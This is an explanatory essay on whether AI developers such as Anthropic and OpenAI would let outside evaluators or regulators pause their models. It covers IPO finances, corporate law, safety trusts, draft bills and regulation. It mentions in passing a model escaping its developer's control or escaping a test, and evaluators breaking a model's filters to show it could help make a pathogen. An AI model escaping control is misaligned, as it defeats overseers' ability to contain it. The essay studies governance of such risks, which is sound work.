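The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised about $81 billion from the public and another $26 billion from seven technology companies, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. At the end of the first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*). It was worth about $4 billion when it published its first safety framework in 2023, according to the newsletter writer itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

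Anthropic's sales depend heavily on new models. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In its prospectus for potential investors, Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

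Suppose Alder earns as much as Anthropic and delays its next model by six weeks. It would normally take in about $7.8 billion in those six weeks, roughly $6.3 billion of it from recent models. If a tenth of the revenue from recent models went to Birch, Alder would lose about $630 million. That share is a guess, and some customers might never come back, but a company that had just raised $107 billion could bear the loss.

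A fall in the share price could cost the owners much more. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). If news of an outside veto lowered the price by a tenth, they would lose about $15 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their personal loss would therefore be closer to $3 billion, or more than $400 million each.

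Anthropic has also committed to spending about $901 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $71 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic could pay that even if it released nothing new. According to prospectus figures cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing. But about $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and Anthropic could hardly pay that without much higher sales. It could therefore easily survive a six-week pause, but a pause of several years might ruin it.

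OpenAI has not listed its shares, so less is known for certain about its finances. The Paypers reports that a Reuters source said in October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. OpenAI is reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

#### When caution pays

Commercial interest can also favour a pause, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a good reason to prevent it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic warns investors it might have to withdraw or retrain a released model "at significant expense". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

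But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and other people would bear the rest of the damage. Suppose Alder is worth $1.5 trillion and its new model might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. A pause would cost Alder $20 billion and reduce the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. It would save Alder's owners an expected $15 billion, which is less than it costs them, but the expected saving for society as a whole would be $50 billion. Directors who considered only the shareholders would therefore release the model, even though an outside judge who counted all the damage would stop them.

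### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic admits in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also warns that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at shareholders' expense. Investors who read these warnings before buying shares would find it hard to claim later that Anthropic hid the possibility of a pause.

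The prospectus gives less reason to expect Anthropic to pause alone. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but wants any further slowing to apply across the industry. As he reads it, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic nevertheless announced the six-week delay to its next model. It already had the investors' money by then, but the founders still had a fortune in shares and the company hopes to borrow in future, so a delay that alarmed the market would have been costly.

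Ten days after Amodei's September essay about pacing the frontier, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said its call for a slower pace was largely about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. This explanation is consistent with the essay, but it also allowed Anthropic to keep selling its newest product.

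Investors were evidently willing to buy shares in a company that might put safety before profit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount the stock because of Anthropic's public purpose, yet the shares rose 17% on their first day. That makes it harder to argue that shareholders would never tolerate a limited veto. Still, they were trusting Anthropic's own leaders to weigh safety against profit, and they might feel differently if an outsider with no stake in the company made that decision.

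### What directors may hand over

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Delaware law puts a corporation's business "under the direction of a board of directors", unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The directors can leave daily work to executives but must supervise them. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which includes informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests before their own.

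Courts rarely second-guess directors who meet these duties, even if their decision loses money. If Alder's board delayed a release after reading worrying test results, a shareholder would have little chance of winning a lawsuit over the delay. The same is true of an ordinary corporation, because avoiding a disaster can benefit shareholders in the long run.

Anthropic and OpenAI have even more freedom because they are public benefit corporations. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law doesn't set how much weight each gets, so directors may choose safety over profit but don't have to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, not members of the public who think the directors have taken too great a risk.

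A promise to obey someone else's order is legally riskier than a pause. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), some shareholders of an oil company had agreed that the directors they chose would vote as a bloc, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements. A Delaware court refused to enforce the agreement because it took away "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment.

A more recent case involved the investment bank Moelis, which had agreed to get its founder's approval before making most important decisions. In 2024 a Delaware judge held that the agreement left too little for the board to decide. Within months, Delaware changed its law to let a corporation promise its shareholders that it won't take certain actions without the consent of a person named in the contract. The state's Supreme Court later reversed the ruling because the plaintiff had sued too late.

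#### Would Alder's contract be valid?

The judge in the Moelis case distinguished contracts that change how a company is governed from ordinary commercial contracts. A bank loan, for example, may bar the borrower from selling its factories without the bank's consent. This limits what the directors can do, but they still run the company.

Suppose Alder signs a two-year contract that lets an institute delay any model by up to six weeks if the institute can get around the model's filters. Alder's directors approve the contract after taking advice. It resembles a loan condition because it covers one kind of decision for a limited time. A court would probably uphold it, although no court is known to have ruled on such a contract.

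A permanent power to stop any training run, internal use or release without giving reasons would be much more vulnerable. For a company that makes only AI models, that power would cover most of what the board has to decide. Alder could reduce the risk by putting the veto in its charter, where Delaware law lets a company give some board powers to others. It could also make the institute a shareholder and use the new law.

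Anthropic's charter already gives a special share, with no economic value, to a trust that is independent of management. The company could create another such share that gives an evaluator a veto over releases. Shareholders would have to approve the change, but the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they could probably pass it on their own. The law therefore gives Alder reason to choose the terms of a veto carefully, but it doesn't explain why no developer has offered one.

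### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the group that comments on the company's safety policy and can request outside reviews. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic.

By late October the trust had four members and one empty seat (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the chairman. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs. The seat opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid quarrels with its leaders, though there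 is no sign that Cuéllar had been lenient with it.

The trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston writes that trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, are now the two members of the board's safety and risk committee.

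The trust has no direct power to stop a model or dismiss the chief executive. If it thought a release was too dangerous, it could ask the directors to intervene, then replace any who refused. The new directors could dismiss Amodei or order him to wait. But replacing directors takes time, and the release might go ahead first.

Critics also doubt that the trust could win a long dispute. Before the prospectus appeared, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" available to a large enough majority of investors. According to Mowshowitz, the structure adopted for the listing lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to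 take charge only after enough founders have left, and thinks its members are better suited to overseeing a company than to judging AI safety.

The trust protects Anthropic from outside shareholders better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. It could still be valuable in a crisis, because founders who publicly overruled Bernanke and his colleagues on a question of safety would be under strong pressure to explain why.

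### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power. It can require safeguards for a model and halt its release, even if OpenAI's rules would otherwise allow it. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's operating business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, made this power one of their conditions for letting the business become a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

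Another condition requires the operating company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary law of public benefit corporations. A director may still be influenced by money, but can't openly defend a risky release by pointing to the revenue.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman, sits on the foundation's board and attends the operating company's board meetings as an observer. The other members OpenAI announced in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. All three were on the operating company's board after the reorganisation, so most of the people who could halt a release also had a duty to help the business succeed.

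The committee isn't known to have used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. OpenAI's announcements about its pauses in summer 2026 don't credit the committee with any of them. The committee may have influenced those decisions in private, or executives may have acted before it needed to. The agreed power covers releases, so it's unclear whether the committee could have stopped the training runs that OpenAI paused.

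This committee comes closer to holding an outside veto than any other body inside the companies. It belongs to a separate non-profit, and OpenAI has promised two state governments that the committee will keep its power. But the promise may not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

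### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors controlled the company through a non-profit and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. OpenAI was then worth more than $80 billion, and its employees held equity.

Employees and investors forced OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman without having to challenge its legal authority. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that the board took him back after five days and that two of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned. Of the four, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

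A body with a veto over releases could face similar pressure. If an institute stopped Alder's most important model for a year, Alder's engineers might move to Birch, and investors might refuse to invest more until Alder ended the contract. Anthropic's listing has made thousands of its employees millionaires on paper, so many of them could lose a lot from a long halt.

But staff would accept a short pause much more easily than the sudden loss of a chief executive. OpenAI's directors gave little explanation for the dismissal, whereas an institute could show Alder's staff how it had broken the filters. Many people at these companies worry about safety themselves, and no revolt is known to have followed the pauses of 2026. But management supported those pauses, and staff would be more likely to resist an order that Altman or Amodei publicly opposed.

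Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought it could. She seems to have been right at least about the legal possibility, since directors chosen by the trust could now dismiss Amodei. Whether the dismissal lasted would depend on the employees and the founders.

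### Money or control?

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that these companies care about more than revenue. OpenAI held back its largest training run and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although it had strong commercial reasons to release the model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Altman also signalled that growing safety risks would keep OpenAI from going ahead with its own stock market listing. Yeni Şafak gives a more ordinary reason for the postponement, that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic.

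These decisions don't show that either company would let someone else make them. A leader who wants to build AI safely, but trusts his own judgment more than anyone else's, would pause voluntarily but refuse to give anyone else a veto. Anthropic comes close to stating this view in its prospectus, which calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company was justifying the founders' power over shareholders, not evaluators, but someone who believed that claim would probably also be reluctant to let an evaluator overrule the founders.

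Outsiders find it difficult to tell whether a developer is protecting its control or its revenue, because both motives usually lead to the same choice. Its response to a shared trigger could help to distinguish them, because each developer would lose much less revenue under a shared trigger than by stopping alone. A company that mainly feared for its revenue should be fairly open to one, while a company that wanted to keep control would object almost as much as it would to a veto over itself alone. Anthropic has asked for collective decisions about slowing down but would give developers a part in them, which suggests that both motives matter.

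David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". He called this a governance problem. It remains one even if the founders are sincere, because they could be wrong about a model, or people with other priorities could succeed them.

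### Should those who know the model best decide?

A developer could defend its control on grounds other than money. Its engineers know the model best, and if the model hurts someone, the company has to answer for it. An institute with a veto would have power over the company without bearing the losses from its mistakes. It might block too many models, since people would blame it for a disaster but hardly notice the benefits lost when it blocked a model. Alder's staff might also become less careful if they thought the institute would catch their errors.

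This is a good argument against giving the whole decision to an outsider. It is weaker against a veto, which would only add a second check to Alder's own. The operator of a nuclear power station is mainly responsible for its safety, but the regulator can still order it to shut down. Alder's contract could similarly leave Alder liable for any harm its model causes.

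## What outside power have developers accepted or asked for?

In its February 2026 safety policy, Anthropic wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. They would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether the company's own arguments are good enough. Anthropic said it could not commit alone to recommendations meant for the whole industry, so it has kept that decision for now.

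A company probably wouldn't have written this if it thought no outsider could ever judge its models or be trusted with its secrets. Developers' requests since then have mostly followed the same pattern, in that they seek outside power that would also bind their rivals and don't offer to obey an outside order that applied only to them. But developers have also resisted laws that would have bound everyone, so rivals can't be their only concern.

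### Anthropic's requests

The plan that Amodei published in June would require a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or make the company withdraw a model already on sale. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The plan did not cover training or internal use. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

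Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that would let the government block models, but only in narrow circumstances. Politico published the text on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. That means more than $1 billion in expected damage, or more than 50 people in danger of death or serious injury. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

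Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bill expressly barred every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

Suppose an evaluator finds that Alder's filters fail and that its model can help a novice make a pathogen. The evaluator would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare a case. If Alder hadn't released the model yet, its lawyers could argue that the risk wasn't imminent. Alder could also have chosen and paid the evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that unlicensed evaluators would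 compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft a few days later. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. Cimino pointed out that a court could also halt a company's internal use of a model, and said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers.

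Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but objected that, under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model would stay in use until a judge ruled. He wants the government to stop the model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI accidents might be impossible to undo. Cimino answered that courts can act quickly in an emergency. That may be true, but a judge could find it hard to assess the evidence about a new model in a day or two.

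Mowshowitz also complains that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the damage thresholds. But the draft concerned the risk of such damage, so the Commerce Department would not have had to wait for the damage to happen. It would have had difficulty proving that something far worse than the actual attack was imminent.

#### Why Anthropic wanted a narrow power

Anthropic had recently faced a government order with few such limits, when export controls led it to shut down two models in June. The Trump administration had also banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Bullock thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main safety bill in the House of Representatives, but says reducing the emergency powers might make sense if you didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

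In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz concludes, less charitably, that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. He is inferring a motive, and Bullock's explanation fits the same facts. Either way, the draft shows that Anthropic wants a judge to be able to refuse the government, a second condition besides equal treatment of its rivals.

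#### The principles of 30 November

Amodei asked for considerably more in his second essay on pacing, which proposed five principles for a law covering all developers at or near the frontier: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Mynavi News reports that under this proposal the authorities could stop a release, a training run or internal use if a model posed an unacceptable risk, provided they followed clear procedures.

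The assessments would begin earlier than under most existing rules. A developer would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when training started and again when staff started using the model. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws. He would leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the regulations.

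It's hard to tell whether Anthropic changed its mind between October and November or whether it asks for more in essays than in bills. Cimino had said that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to write into a bill, and that Anthropic would rewrite the part about state laws. Diario TI reports Bullock's harsher view that the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes. A revised bill that included the power to stop training would be much better evidence of Anthropic's position than the essay.

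#### How the waiting period would work

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. He made it weeks after Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Under the "speed limits" proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. It could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*).

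A waiting period between model generations matters most when AI research is automated fastest. Suppose each of Alder's models could build its successor in 30 days. Without a wait, Alder could produce about 12 generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to three. If building a successor took only one day, a 90-day wait would still limit Alder to four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 24.

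Unless the law defined "much more capable" carefully, Alder could avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period would prevent this.

The waiting period would begin automatically, whereas the other powers Amodei wants would require someone to find a danger first. It would apply only to the company that had trained the new model. An outside agency that could extend the period could veto one important use of the model, even while the model stayed inside the company.

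### OpenAI and the others

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

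Developers cite competition as the reason the standards should apply to all of them. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic made a similar argument in February.

But OpenAI's statement doesn't provide for an outside judge. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's admission that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment". If each company made that judgment itself, it would still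 decide for itself when to pause, even under a common standard.

In May 2023 Altman asked for something stronger, telling a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable models and take licences away from companies that failed to meet safety standards. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its position, but the change suggests that a request made when no law is close to passing is weak evidence of what a company would accept.

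The other large developers have been less specific. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI both said they supported Amodei's September essay. That essay mainly asked for evaluators and coordination, so supporting it didn't commit either of them to obeying a regulator. Meanwhile, *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

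Microsoft made a clearer proposal in 2023, suggesting that the government license highly capable models. Licensing would have given an agency power over every developer's releases. Meta has shown the least interest in outside control. It put $65 million into this year's elections, money that Mowshowitz describes as being against AI regulation, but later withdrew $25 million.

### What the law already allows

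The European Union has a power much like the one Amodei asked for in June. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request a model's documents and test the model. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict sales or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's recent sales.

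The Commission isn't known to have used its power to restrict a frontier model's sales. That power depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe, so it's unclear whether the Commission could stop a training run in California or a model's release in the United States. But within Europe, its authority covers every developer of the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code in 2025 that explains how to comply with the Act, and xAI signed the code's safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

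American states have mostly required disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in early 2026, and Amodei counts all three as transparency legislation.

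None of these laws appears to let an official order a pause. An official in California could learn that Alder's model had escaped from a test, and could sue if Alder hid it, but the law wouldn't require Alder to stop training. States can still seek a pause in court. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring it from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have to stop that testing while its rivals continued.

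#### Bills in Congress

Two House bills from July would give the federal government a more direct power. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the release of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Companies would also have to publish plans for severe risks and submit to reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the act, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a package of AI bills could reach a vote in December.

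The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports fines of up to $20 million a day for a company that ignored an emergency order. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so it could afford the fine for a while. The fine alone might not make it comply, though a public refusal would harm it far more in other ways.

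#### The White House Accord

President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

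The auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own safety rules and report this to the directors, who could then order a pause. But the auditor has no known power under the accord to order one itself. The accord shows that six competing companies will accept similar outside scrutiny at the same time, which is a smaller commitment than agreeing to obey the same outsider.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they could stop | Whom it covers |
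|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan, June 2026 | Government, after outside tests | Release | Developers above a computing threshold |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release and use, including internal use | The largest developers |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Regulators | Training, internal use and release | All frontier developers |
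| OpenAI's statement, November 2026 | No one named | Progress beyond agreed capability limits | Developers that agree |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal government | Release | Frontier developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | Operation of a dangerous system | Developers above cost and revenue thresholds |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Sale in the EU | Developers that sell there |
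| California, New York and Illinois laws | No official | Nothing directly | The largest developers |
| White House Accord | Each company | Nothing without the company's consent | Six signatories |

None of these is a full shared trigger. Even the strongest would let a regulator judge each company's model separately.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought would damage start-ups.

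Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar objection to the November essay. He argued that expensive rules would favor companies that can afford large legal teams and keep others out of the market. He also complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about restraining the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from California's law. The company's framework for federal legislation would also exempt them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. An ordinary start-up like Argil would fall far below both thresholds.

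The exemption addresses the complaint about small companies better than the one about serious competitors. A newcomer that raised enough money to challenge Anthropic would soon spend $1 billion a year on research, so the rules would start to apply just as it became a threat. It would then have to meet standards that the older companies had helped write. An exemption can't remove the older companies' advantage, but a regulator could reduce it by writing the standards itself.

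The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture because it would burden the leaders most. If Alder trained the most capable model, it could not use that model in research on better ones for two or three months, while Birch used the time to catch up. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for this unless it expected to fall behind or Congress to refuse.

Le Pogam's worry about the officials is a better reason for limiting their power than for giving them none. Amodei asked in June for protection against political favouritism, and his November principles call for clear procedures. Anthropic's draft bill contained the most definite safeguard, a requirement for a judge's order, which safety advocates attacked more than any other part. Congress could let an official stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

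### Asking for limits that a company could set itself

Critics also ask why Anthropic needs a law to make it do what it thinks is right. The clearest example is the waiting period, which Amodei wants Congress to set at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic waits only 14. He admits that this is much shorter, but describes it as an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

His defence is that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, however careful the others are. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Mowshowitz notes with approval. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days, it would go about 11 weeks longer than it does now without using its best model for research, in a race where a lead may last only a few months. Its older models could continue the work, so it would lose less than 11 weeks of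 progress, but the loss could still be serious.

This is a fair reason for Anthropic not to adopt the whole proposal alone, but it doesn't explain why the company keeps control of the 14-day wait. Anthropic could let METR extend the wait by two weeks if METR found something worrying in the new model. This would usually be a small burden on Anthropic, and it would give an outsider binding power for the first time. Anthropic has opened its offices to METR without waiting for its rivals, but METR can still only inspect and publish.

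The same complaint applies to OpenAI. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company has called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. OpenAI could name an outside body to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for the next limit. Even if the judgment were only advisory, it would show how the standard was supposed to work.

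### When the law would have bound everyone

If rivals were the only obstacle, developers should have welcomed any law that covered all of them. California tried to pass such a law in 2024, Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered any company that did business in the state and trained a sufficiently expensive model. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop them.

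OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would have had to comply with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

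The companies' positions may have changed since then, because the dangers are easier to see after the incidents of 2026. But the dispute shows that a developer may reject an outside power because of who holds it or how early it can act, even if it binds the developer's rivals. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill raised much the same concern about early government action as the company had in 2024.

Developers have also accepted some outside power over themselves, without similar promises from their rivals, when they got something in return. OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general that a safety committee could halt its releases, because it needed their consent to reorganise its business. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to work with the government on future releases, but the department kept the right to restore them.
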